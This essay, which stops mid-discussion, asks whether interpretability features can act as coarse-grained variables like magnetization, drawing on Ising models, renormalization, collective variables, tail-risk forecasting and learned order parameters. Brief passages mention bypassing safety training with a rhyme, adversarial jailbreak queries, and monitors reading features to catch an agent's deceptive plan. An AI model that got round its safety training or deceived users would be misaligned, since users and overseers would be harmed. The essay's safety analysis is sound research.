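# Learned features as collective variables: can interpretability supply a coarse-grained theory of neural networks?

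## Order parameters in physics and features in neural networks

A gram of iron contains roughly 10²² atoms, but how strongly it deflects a compass needle mostly depends on one number, the magnetization. Physicists call the complete list of what every atom is doing the microstate. A coarse variable is a quantity, like the magnetization, that they compute from the microstate while discarding most of its detail. An effective theory uses only coarse variables and predicts certain chosen quantities to a known accuracy within a known range.

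Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, pose a similar problem. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) put the number of adjustable parameters in a model like ChatGPT at around 10¹¹. An engineer with access to the model can read every one of them and still have little idea why it gives the answers it does. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, have found larger units, which they call features and circuits. Some of them, and some physicists, now want to know whether these units could summarize the state of a network the way magnetization summarizes the state of a piece of iron.

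### Disorganized and organized complexity

The main reason for doubt goes back to Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948), which sorted scientific problems by how many variables they involve and how those variables are related. Classical mechanics can easily handle one ball on a billiard table, but ten or fifteen balls take too much labor. With millions of balls the problem becomes easy again if one asks only for averages, such as how many balls hit a given stretch of rail each second or how far a ball travels between collisions. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Life insurance depends on it, since a company can predict quite well how many customers will die in a given period but not when any one of them will.

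The averages work only because the balls move in a disordered way. Weaver pointed out that if the balls start in a row parallel to one rail and move along parallel paths, they never collide, and the statistical method fails. His third class, organized complexity, covers problems in which many parts depend on one another in a definite arrangement, such as what a gene is, why an evening primrose opens when it does, and what sets the price of wheat. Weaver thought that neither the old mathematics of a few variables nor the new mathematics of averages could deal with these problems, and that science had to learn how to do so over the next fifty years.

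A trained neural network seems to belong to the third class. Randomly shuffling its parameters doesn't change their average or spread, but it makes the network useless.

Yet the statistical physics of neural networks has mostly worked with averages over random ensembles. In the standard setup, the theorist draws each component of the training inputs independently at random and takes the correct answers from a second, randomly chosen "teacher" network. The theorist then calculates the average behavior as the network and training set grow large. This can give precise results. For a single-layer network whose parameters can only be +1 or −1, Mézard reports, the error on new examples drops abruptly to zero once there are about 1.25 training examples per parameter. But Mézard complains that such setups ignore the structure of real data. For example, images of handwritten digits in a standard collection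 have 784 pixels each but vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism of classical deep learning theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

Those complaints concern the data, and a better model of data would answer them. *Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking* (Li, 2022) raises an objection about the networks themselves. It argues that deep networks are organized systems in Weaver's sense, so the usual physics of disorganized systems does not fit them. A small change in one place can spread across every scale of an organized system, so treating the finer interactions as noise discards the regularities too. If this is right, it is a problem for any coarse theory of the usual static kind. But the argument is openly speculative, and its experiments use one image classifier of about ten million parameters.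 Li also constructs an order parameter for deep networks, which suggests that the disagreement is about which coarse variables to use.

Physics has always studied ordered systems as well as disordered ones. McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence* that diamond and graphite consist of identical carbon atoms, and only the way the atoms interact and bond makes diamond hard and transparent and graphite soft and black. Even Weaver's row of balls is easy to describe without statistics. Because the balls are ordered, two numbers, the row's distance from the rail and its speed, are enough to give the position of every ball along its path.

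### A magnet in one equation

The Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet, is a grid of N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighboring spins have energy −J when they agree and +J when they disagree, so alignment lowers the energy, while heat flips spins at random. The magnetization m is the average of all the spins. Above a critical temperature Tc, up and down spins cancel and m is zero. Below Tc, more spins point one way than the other and m is nonzero. A collective quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and nonzero in the ordered phase is called an order parameter.

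Mézard gives the textbook calculation of its value. Pick one spin with z neighbors. The neighbors act on it like a magnetic field whose strength is J times their sum. That sum fluctuates, and the mean-field approximation replaces it with its average, zJm. Statistical mechanics then supplies the average value of a single spin in a field h at temperature T (measured in units of energy): it is tanh(h/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at +1 and −1. The chosen spin is no different from any other, so its average must itself equal m. With no outside field, therefore,

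m = tanh(zJm/T) = tanh(m Tc/T), with Tc = zJ.

The constant Tc combines the number of neighbors and the strength of the coupling. Near m = 0, the S-curve on the right side of the equation has slope Tc/T. Above the critical temperature Tc, that slope is less than one, so the curve meets the straight line on the left side only at the origin, and m = 0 is the only solution. Below Tc, two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, and the magnet settles into one of them.

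We can find the positive solution at T = 0.9 Tc with a pocket calculator. With an initial guess of m = 1, the right-hand side gives 0.80. Substituting 0.80 for m gives 0.71, the next step gives 0.66, and the sequence settles at about 0.53. At that value, roughly 76 percent of the spins point up and the rest point down. The solution is 0.17 at 0.99 Tc and 0.96 at half of Tc.

A finite magnet with no outside field can flip as a whole, so its magnetization averages to zero in the long run. To get a definite answer, theorists add a tiny field, let the number of spins grow without limit, and only then remove the field. An order parameter in the strict sense is therefore defined only in the limit of very large systems. The mean-field step can also fail. It is exact when every spin interacts equally with every other, but it predicts a nonexistent transition for spins in a single line.

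This only partly answers Weaver, because a magnet is about the simplest ordered system there is. Nearly every spin points the same way as its neighbors, so the average loses little information. Spin glasses are magnets in which the interactions favor alignment for some pairs of spins and opposition for others, at random. In the standard solvable model, each spin at low temperature leans toward a direction of its own, but the average over all spins is still zero, so the magnetization doesn't reveal this order. Theorists captured it by imagining two copies of the same glass and calculating their overlap, the average over all sites of the product of the two copies' spins. The distribution of that overlap serves as the order parameter.

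A spin glass is closer to a neural network than the magnet is. John Hopfield's 1982 memory network, an ancestor of current systems, has exactly the form of a spin glass, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) explains. Each connection between its neurons can be positive or negative.

### Collective variables

Every spin contributes equally to magnetization. "Collective variable" is a broader term for any coarse variable that many parts jointly determine and that describes how the whole behaves. The vocabulary goes back at least to the early 1950s, when David Bohm and David Pines published a series of papers on "a collective description" of the electrons in a metal. Electrons repel one another over long distances, so none of them moves independently, and tracking them one at a time doesn't explain their behavior.

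As Pines (2016), in *Emergent Behavior in Strongly Correlated Electron Systems*, recounts, the two physicists worked instead with fluctuations in the electrons' density. For each wave pattern q they took the sum

ρ_q = Σ exp(−i q·x)

over the positions x of all the electrons. It measures how strongly the electrons bunch together in that pattern, and every electron contributes to it. *Exact equation for classical many-particle systems in closed form* (2014) credits Bohm and Pines with the first use of these sums, which it calls collective coordinates.

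The exact equation for how ρ_q changes still contains the positions and velocities of individual electrons. Bohm and Pines argued that one troublesome term adds up a great many contributions with random phases, which nearly cancel, and they dropped it. At long wavelengths a second leftover term is small as well. What remains is

d²ρ_q/dt² = −ω_p² ρ_q,

the equation of a weight bobbing on a spring, with a frequency ω_p that depends only on the density, charge and mass of the electrons. No individual electron appears in it.

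The theory implied that a fast electron passing through a metal film should lose energy in units of a fixed size. For aluminum the calculated unit was 14.7 electronvolts, and experimenters had already measured about 15.9. For beryllium the figures were 18.8 and 19.0. Within a few years experimenters had traced the characteristic energy losses of almost every solid they tested mainly to the same oscillation. At short wavelengths the description fails, and the electrons behave like weakly interacting individual particles.

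People who simulate molecules use the term more practically. *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022) defines a collective variable as a function that maps a molecule's full configuration, three coordinates for each atom, to a far smaller set of numbers. The distance between the two ends of a protein chain is one example. Zhu, Trizio and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, explain why these variables are needed. A simulation advances about a femtosecond per step, and a protein often takes a millisecond or longer to fold, so simulating the folding takes a trillion steps or more.

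So the researcher picks a few collective variables s and works with the free energy F(s) = −T log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of finding the molecule at s. Stable shapes are valleys in F(s). A method called metadynamics keeps adding small repulsive bumps at the molecule's current value of s until the valley fills and the molecule escapes into the next one. The researcher can then recover the shape of F(s) from the record of the bumps.

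The reduced description depends on choosing s well. According to *Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques* (2024), the reduced motion should agree with the motion of the full molecule, slow changes should separate cleanly from fast ones, and the reduced motion should preferably have no memory, so that its future depends only on the present value of s. Collective variables can usefully describe proteins, which were among Weaver's examples of organized complexity. But there is no general recipe for choosing these variables comparable to the magnet's average. Much of the review by Zhu and colleagues covers ways to use machine learning to find suitable variables for a given problem.

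### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The neurons' outputs are called activations. The weights start at random values, and a training program repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with the input. The network's microstate could therefore be either the full list of weights or the full list of activations on a particular input.

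The word "feature" has no agreed formal definition, and Simon and colleagues count supplying one among the field's open problems. People use it to mean either a property of the input, such as a text's being in French, or whatever inside the network represents that property, which is usually thought to be a direction in the space of activations. A direction defines a weighted sum, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed number and adds the results. If the sum is high for French text and low for everything else, that direction represents French. The sum is then a coarse variable like the magnetization, except that different neurons have different weights.

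A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, an image classifier might contain a circuit that combines two edge features into a corner feature.

Superposition makes it harder to treat features as independent quantities with laws of their own, because the value along one feature's direction can include contributions from other features. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a network may have use for more features than that. The layer can store three features by spreading their directions 120 degrees apart, but the directions then overlap. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the values along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and the next layer can remove the unwanted values by setting negatives to zero. If the first two features are both active at strength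 1, the value along each of their directions is only ½. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active at the same time.

Few such laws exist at present. Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. They would treat it as the biology of deep learning and build the physics separately, from quantities that mean less to humans. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) would instead apply physics to the features themselves, using renormalization (the stepwise removal of fine detail) and tests of when the discarded detail can safely vary (separation of scales).

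### What a coarse theory would be a theory of

"A theory of neural networks" can mean at least three things, and success with one of them guarantees nothing about the others.

A coarse-grained theory of neural networks can describe training. Here the microstate is the weights θ, and the equation of motion is the training rule, in its simplest form θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L, where L is the error and η the step size. Simon and colleagues stress that this process is fully observable, since anyone running it can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is the number of weights and the way they interact. A coarse theory would follow a few summary quantities through training and predict when the network acquires some ability.

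A theory of computation takes the trained weights as given and describes how the activations produced by one input change from layer to layer. Its coarse variables would be features, and it would succeed if the features active in one layer were enough to determine those in the next, without information about individual neurons. Such a theory could explain why a model gave a particular answer without explaining how the model came to work that way.

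Alternatively, researchers can compare trained networks that differ in size, training data or random starting weights, and look for a few numbers that distinguish them. A theory of this kind doesn't involve time, and neither does the magnet equation, which gives the settled magnetization at a given temperature. Evidence that separately trained networks often arrive at similar internal representations is somewhat encouraging for this approach, although Simon and colleagues caution that the degree of similarity depends on how one measures it.

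Any coarse description gives something up. Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai (2016), in *Neural Coarse-Graining*, observe that order parameters carry over from one system to another far better than detailed models do, and that some questions become unanswerable because the details they depend on are gone. They also want an order parameter to predict its own future, and point out a trap in that demand. A variable that never changes predicts itself perfectly and says nothing about the system. Four questions, put together, guard against such empty successes:

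1. How many numbers does the description keep, and out of how many?
2. Do those numbers close, in the sense that their present values fix their next ones with no further help from the microstate (or, where time plays no part, fix the quantity of interest)?
3. What do they predict, and how accurately?
4. Which changes to the system does the description survive?

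## The proposal that features can serve as coarse variables

Greenspan and colleagues propose applying renormalization to neural networks, a plan they call scale-aware interpretability. They want a principled way to decide which features an analyst can ignore, and a limit on the resulting error. They don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

### One step of renormalization

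In a renormalization step, a physicist removes the finest detail by averaging or summing over it, then rescales what remains so that it looks like the original system with different constants.

A single line of Ising spins shows how this works. Let K = J/T be the strength of the coupling between neighbors relative to the temperature. The probability of any arrangement of spins is proportional to a product of factors exp(K s s′), one for each neighboring pair. Now sum over both values of every second spin. If the spin being removed has neighbors a and b, the sum is 2 cosh 2K when a and b agree and 2 when they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would favor agreement by exactly the same ratio if

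K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Half the spins are gone, and the rest form a new Ising line with coupling K′. The physicist can then halve all distances, so that neighboring spins are one unit apart again, and repeat the step. A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough distances the spins look independent, which is why a line of spins has no magnetic transition at any temperature above zero.

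Most systems have several such constants. Physicists call a constant relevant if it grows from step to step, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. In a two-dimensional magnet near its critical temperature, the gap between the actual and critical temperatures is relevant and doubles each time the length scale doubles. The shape of the grid, such as square or triangular, is irrelevant because it makes less difference at each step. Magnets that differ only in irrelevant ways approach the same fixed point, a set of constants that further steps leave unchanged, and so they behave alike at large scales, which is called universality.

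Removing the wrong variables can make the description worse. Greenspan and colleagues point out that removing alternate spins from a two-dimensional grid creates direct couplings between distant spins. The resulting description is exact but unwieldy, and deleting the long-range couplings makes it approximate.

### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

Greenspan and colleagues use "implicit renormalization" to mean the way a network itself sorts information into coarse and fine. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Adding noise to a picture wipes out texture first and the overall composition last, so a network that starts from pure noise determines the composition before the edges and textures. The noise level serves as a scale built in by the designers. Language models have no such built-in scale.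 They track slowly changing facts, such as the topic and the speaker, alongside the grammar of the current phrase, but nobody knows which ordering from coarse to fine best matches what happens inside them.

An analyst performs "explicit renormalization" afterwards, using a method such as grouping similar neurons or keeping only the directions along which activations vary most. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's size sets the level of detail. With a larger dictionary, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

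The proposal depends on the analyst's divisions matching the network's. That match needs separate evidence, because a clustering tool will return clusters for any network, even an untrained one.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely a model is to refuse a request for help with building a weapon. Under the scheme, the analyst has to supply three things:

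- a set of features, which can be any quantities computed from the network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients
- a scale that orders the features from coarse to fine, with a cutoff somewhere along it
- an observable, here the probability of refusal, with an error budget of perhaps one percentage point.

The procedure should then return a smaller set of features, a ranking of them by their effect on the observable, and a bound on how much the discarded features could change the observable.

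A feature's relevance in this scheme always depends on the observable. A feature for French text might have almost no effect on whether the model refuses but still determine the language of the refusal. The observable also sets when to stop coarse-graining. Greenspan and colleagues expect that continuing to coarse-grain a network would eventually leave only meaningless noise, so they stop at the scale where they can measure the behavior of interest.

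They also want the coarse features at each scale to summarize everything in the finer features that matters at that scale, which is close to what closure requires. They don't promise a short list of features, and say that networks represent so many things that even the coarse description may need many dimensions. The proposal could therefore meet its own goals without finding anything as compact as magnetization.

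### The guarantee

The central property is separation of scales. Write c for the features the analyst keeps, d for everything discarded and X for the observable. Greenspan and colleagues want

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings d and d′ of the discarded part. In words, once the coarse description is fixed, no change confined to the discarded part can move X by more than ε.

The word "any" creates a difficulty because small effects can add up. Suppose there are a million discarded features, each able to shift a refusal probability by at most 0.00001. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.01, which is within the error budget. If they all have the same sign, the bound on their sum is 10, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. Weaver's billiard balls had the same problem, since their averages stopped being reliable if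 someone lined up the balls.

Greenspan and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote, where they say they think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable and describe a strict bound on every discarded component as the ideal. This is a big concession for a paper with "worst-case guarantees" in its title, because a probabilistic bound can handle the random signs but not an adversary who aligns them.

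Work on small networks suggests that strict bounds are hard to get. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied one-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind most language models, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding how a network worked allowed shorter proofs that its accuracy exceeded some minimum. But the parts of the network with no discernible pattern left small errors, and a proof has to assume that these compound in the worst way. The paper calls this a key obstacle and suggests settling for guarantees about the typical case.

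Strict guarantees exist for narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) freezes everything outside a circuit at fixed values and requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a small neighborhood around chosen examples. That covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to the examples, and everything outside the circuit is held at only one set of values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit stays the same under any sufficiently small edit to the dataset. It runs a circuit-finding algorithm on many copies of the dataset, each with some examples randomly deleted, and certifies a component as in or out of the circuit only if the runs agree consistently enough. This guarantee doesn't limit how much the rest of the network can affect the output.

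### Where networks differ from magnets

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, worked through the procedure for one class of networks. They start from infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics is simple, and add weak interactions. They write the function a network learns as a sum of patterns, or modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on from easiest to hardest to learn. Without the interactions, a network trained on P examples recovers on average a fraction

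λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k in the correct answer. Here κ is the amount of noise in training, and λ_k, which measures how readily the network picks up mode k, falls in proportion to 1/k^(1+α). The network learns the modes with λ_k well above κ/P and mostly misses those well below it. The changeover comes near k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)), so if α = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of modes learned.

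Each renormalization step removes the hardest remaining modes and rescales k. Peraza Coppola and colleagues could still classify interactions as relevant or irrelevant. They also found a form of universality, since with enough data the networks approach the same simple limit without interactions. But the interactions are not local. Every mode interacts with every other, whereas a spin in a magnet interacts directly with only a few neighbors. Scaling dimensions, the exponents physicists normally use to describe how fast a quantity grows or shrinks, are no longer well defined, so they had to devise a substitute. Renormalization can therefore be done for a network, at least close to the infinite-width limit. However, the modes are mathematical patterns across inputs, and none of them is guaranteed to mean something to a person.

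Greenspan and colleagues concede that, for networks in general, "nearby" has no obvious meaning. It could refer to neighboring words, similar training examples or similar activations. They see no fundamental reason for networks to have fixed points, and they don't expect universality to hold in every case. They also admit that nobody yet knows what principle should govern the rescaling, because networks have no physical units. Rescaling is half of the procedure, and without it there is no standard for deciding whether a quantity has grown or shrunk.

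They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features. In physics, this term describes quantities that shrink at every step but still alter the large-scale behavior. An analyst who ranked features only by how fast they faded would discard these.

A reader of *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post on the same idea, asked whether these methods, given chemical readings from every point in a tiger's body, could tell you anything about its tissues or only about its overall thermodynamics. The tiger is another example of Weaver's organized complexity. The reply drew a comparison to semiconductors, where physicists treat the regular crystal as a background, model the nearest few impurities one by one and average over the distant ones. A network's behavior might similarly come from a few messy circuits plus a statistical background.

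This is a sensible answer to the objection that physics only works on uniform systems. But a semiconductor, unlike a tiger, has an underlying regular crystal, and nobody has shown that a language model has a similarly regular structure. Finding the messy circuits would still require ordinary interpretability.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues instead want the physics of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics," to describe training through aggregate statistics and to put accurate predictions of average behavior ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. One of its successes concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. In the usual setup, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the network's settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers tune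 it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This is a coarse law that holds across network sizes and doesn't involve features.

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to give interpretability a firmer theoretical basis. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions, that features and circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, that each is active on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built out of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains anatomy. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, its discovery of induction heads, which are attention components that continue repeated patterns in a text, has already prompted several mathematical studies of how they arise.

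Greenspan and colleagues hope for features that both mean something to people and obey quantitative laws. Simon and colleagues are less hopeful that the same features can do both, because meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. They give the example of trying to write a formula that tells cats from dogs using pixel values.

It's a fair challenge, but it only shows that computing a cat feature from pixels is complicated. The feature could take millions of weights to compute and still combine with other features in a simple way. Researchers can measure whether it does.

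### Rare failures

Averages may be the wrong thing to predict if the aim is safety. A reader raised this objection to *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that calls for a search for simple, physics-like laws of language models. The reader expects failures to come from narrow exploits and odd corner cases, not from an overall quantity crossing a threshold. If a one-sentence rhyme can bypass a model's safety training, a number averaged over millions of parameters won't reveal that weakness. The author replied that studying features and circuits in detail is also useful, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

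The objection seems right if the coarse variable is a single global average. Magnetization is reliable because it averages over so many spins. With 10²² spins, away from the critical temperature, its random fluctuations are about one part in 10¹¹. A harmful reply, however, is one event rather than an average, and it can be enough to cause damage.

Features are less exposed to this problem, because a feature can be inactive on nearly every input and strongly active on one, so an analyst who keeps that feature keeps the corner case. But the analyst may drop such a feature, because one that is almost never active is likely to look unimportant in any ranking based on typical inputs.

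A coarse theory can also predict rare events directly. Each query has some probability of producing a particular harmful reply, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how high that probability gets for the worst of n queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests a law in which the negative logarithm of the worst probability falls as a power of n. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved for a hundredfold increase in queries, so the worst of a million should have about 10⁻². Although the law has only two fitted numbers, its forecasts were often accurate in practice.

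*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried a similar approach on 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 requests 25 times each. Risk estimates from 30 percent of the queries could be used to model the risk from the other 70 percent. The tail matters because rare queries become likely over many tries. If one query in a million exceeds some danger level, a million independent queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does.

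These results show that a coarse theory doesn't have to be a theory of averages. But neither result uses features, and both assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when someone chooses queries to find a jailbreak.

*Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, a post by a collaborator of Greenspan, argues that critics who demand a full proof of safety are asking too much. People believe that the sun will rise tomorrow without a subatomic model of it, and that a bridge will stand without a particle-by-particle proof. The post suggests local guarantees as a more realistic goal. In some disordered materials, distant impurities affect a given spot only through a few smooth averages. If networks had a similar property, an analyst might prove that a model completes one sentence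 in the same way as similar sentences, apart from small and simple differences. The post acknowledges that it is speculative.

Bridge engineers trust bulk models of steel because they have tested a lot of steel and because nobody can choose where each atom in a girder goes. The comparison with neural networks is limited because a chatbot's user chooses every word of the prompt. Tests on ordinary prompts would therefore be weak evidence for separation of scales, and an analyst would need to search deliberately for inputs where it fails.

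### Computational irreducibility

Another objection is that there may be no shortcut for predicting some systems. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to carry out about a million steps of computation. An AI agent acting in a complicated environment could well be computationally irreducible. If so, the critics argue, studying its internals won't reveal what it will do any faster than running it.

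In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducibility rules out coarse prediction. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors, which gives eight possible neighborhoods and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse symbol, and looked for cases where the coarse symbols obeyed an exact rule of their own. In these cases closure is exact, so running the fine system and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule.

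They found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If you group its cells in threes and write 1 for a block only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which solid regions of 1s shrink at a steady rate. You can't use the coarse rule to predict where a particular small structure will appear, but you can use it to predict exactly how the large ones decay.

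The result for rule 110 is less encouraging. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules proven irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step and stays there, by marking blocks that read 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces. The coarse variable predicts itself perfectly because it stays at 0 after the first step, which is the trivial kind of success that Guttenberg and colleagues warned about. The other reductions they found for rule 110 kept most of the detail. With blocks of eleven cells, for instance, they could eliminate only 463 of the 2,048 possible block states.

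In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the two physicists argue that almost every cellular automaton has an exact coarse description at a large enough scale. This makes it hard to maintain that irreducible systems allow no coarse laws. But the system determines which coarse quantities have laws, and these may not be the ones we want to predict. For example, a safety analyst who needs to know whether an agent will deceive its user can't substitute a question that is easier to answer.

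Irreducibility also matters less for some uses of interpretability than for others. A language model passes each input through a fixed number of layers, and a monitor can read a feature as the model runs. The monitor only has to recognize a bad plan before the agent acts on it, so it doesn't need to predict the model's computation in advance. Irreducibility matters more for forecasting what the agent will do next week, because that depends on everything the agent encounters in the meantime.

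## Coarse variables that machine learning found in a magnet and a glass

Interpretability researchers usually find features by training one program to look for patterns inside another, so they have a candidate variable before they have a theory of what it does. Similarly, some physicists give a learning algorithm raw snapshots of a material, get back a formula for a coarse variable, and then decide whether it belongs in a theory of the material or just happens to predict well. So far, the answer seems to differ between a magnet and a glass.

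### Compressing a block of spins

Someone who renormalizes a magnet has to choose what to keep at each step, and for an unfamiliar system that choice is mostly guesswork. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a rule for making it automatically. Take a small block of spins, a buffer of spins around it, and the environment E, which is everything beyond the buffer. Replace the block with one coarse spin h, chosen so that knowing h tells you as much as possible about E. The measure is the mutual information,

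I(h; E) = Σ p(h, e) log [ p(h, e) / (p(h) p(e)) ],

where the sum runs over all values of h and all arrangements e of the environment. It is zero if h and E are independent. As an invented example, suppose the environment is a single distant spin that is equally often up and down. If h matches it half the time, the mutual information is zero. If h matches it three times in four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits, and if h always matches it, one bit.

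Nearby spins tend to agree for purely local reasons, so without the buffer, h could score well by recording details that make no difference a few sites away.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a small neural network to maximize this quantity, using only snapshots of a two-dimensional Ising magnet, without the energy formula. For a block of two by two spins, the trained network gave all four spins equal weight, so h pointed whichever way most of them pointed. This is majority rule, a standard way to coarse-grain a magnet since the 1960s, and it amounts to a local version of the magnetization. With larger blocks, the network put most of its weight on the edge spins, which interact most directly with the outside. It weighted all spins equally only in the smallest block, where every spin is on the edge.

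They then applied the learned rule repeatedly to a grid of 128 by 128 spins. Grids that started slightly below the critical temperature Tc looked colder after each step, and grids that started slightly above it looked hotter. The dividing line located Tc to within 1 percent. The rate at which the two groups separated gave the exponent ν in

ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν),

where ξ is the distance over which spins remain correlated. The exact value is 1, which means that halving the gap to Tc doubles ξ. Koch-Janusz and Ringel found 1.0 ± 0.15. That rules out the mean-field value of ½, but it isn't a sharp test. A similar magnet whose spins have three possible states instead of two has ν = 5/6, only just outside the error bar.

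### A variable that is not visible in the data

Because majority rule is easy to guess, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also tried the dimer model, in which short rods called dimers lie along the edges of a square grid so that exactly one rod touches every grid point. The useful large-scale variable is a height assigned to each square of the grid. On a clockwise walk around a grid point, the height rises by 1 at each empty edge and falls by 3 at a rod. The walk crosses three empty edges and one rod, so it ends at the height where it started. At alternate grid points, the same rule applies counterclockwise. The large-scale theory of the rods describes how this height slopes, and physicists treat the slope as an electric field.

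The training data contained only the positions of the rods, yet the learned weights picked out the patterns that correspond to a uniform slope. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, repeated this with a much faster algorithm. Some of their learned filters measure the sine and cosine of the height. The scaling dimension of these quantities determines how quickly their correlations fade with distance, and comparing it with theory is a far stricter test than the magnet's exponent. At very high temperature they obtained 1.00037, against a theoretical value of 1.

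Koch-Janusz and Ringel also scattered pairs of extra spins over the grid as a decoy. The two spins in each pair were locked together but independent of everything else, so the pairs formed a conspicuous pattern that carried no information about distant regions. The mutual-information network gave them no weight. When a standard network was trained to reproduce the data with only a few coarse variables, those variables represented the pairs and not the rods.

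### Softness

A liquid that cools too fast to crystallize becomes a glass. Its particles slow down enormously, although a snapshot of the glass looks much like one of the liquid. Most particles stay in place while small groups suddenly rearrange. In *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015) asked whether a particle's surroundings show that it is about to move.

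They simulated 10,000 particles and described each one's neighborhood with a list F of 166 numbers, which record how densely neighbors sit at various distances and the angles between them. They then took examples of particles that were about to rearrange and particles that had stayed put for a long time, and fitted a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups. A particle's softness is its position relative to that boundary,

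S = w·F − b,

a weighted sum of the 166 descriptors minus a constant. Among particles outside the training set, about 90 percent of those about to rearrange had positive softness. Two of the descriptors, both measures of how many close neighbors a particle has, gave 77 percent accuracy on their own.

Softness also obeys a simple law. The probability that a particle rearranges fits

P = exp(Σ − ΔE/T),

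the standard formula for crossing an energy barrier ΔE, in which Σ reflects the number of ways across. Both quantities fall roughly in a straight line as softness rises: ΔE = e₀ − e₁S and Σ = Σ₀ − Σ₁S. Substituting these and collecting the terms in S gives

ln P = (Σ₀ − e₀/T) + S(e₁/T − Σ₁).

The second bracket is zero at T₀ = e₁/Σ₁, so softness should make no difference at that temperature. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated T₀ at four densities, and it closely matched the temperatures at which other researchers had found that sluggish, glassy motion begins. The match is a good result because nobody had used those temperatures to fit the classifier.

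However, softness doesn't give a closed theory, because it doesn't predict how softness itself changes. Schoenholz and colleagues first assumed that each particle keeps its softness until it moves, and tried to predict how quickly the liquid loses its original arrangement. The prediction got worse at long times, especially in colder liquids, because a particle's softness changes when its neighbors rearrange. They got excellent agreement only after they measured how softness drifts in the simulation and added that to the model. They said they had no theory of this drift, and that such a theory would be a theory of glassy dynamics.

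The weights also don't automatically carry over from one material to another. For liquid silica, *Unifying framework for strong and fragile liquids via machine learning* (2020) describes training separate classifiers for silicon and oxygen atoms. Softness was distributed very differently than in the earlier simulated glass, but the barrier law held again.

### Prediction, discovery and certification

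*Certifying Learned Variables*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), uses the magnet and the glass to distinguish three achievements. Prediction is accuracy on cases not used to fit the model. Discovery is finding a quantity with the right form for a theory, such as a local average. Certification is having good reason to believe that the quantity's law would still hold under every change that shouldn't matter.

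A quantity can predict well without deserving certification. Freeborn uses the well-known example of an image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow. It may classify every test photograph correctly and still misclassify a wolf photographed indoors.

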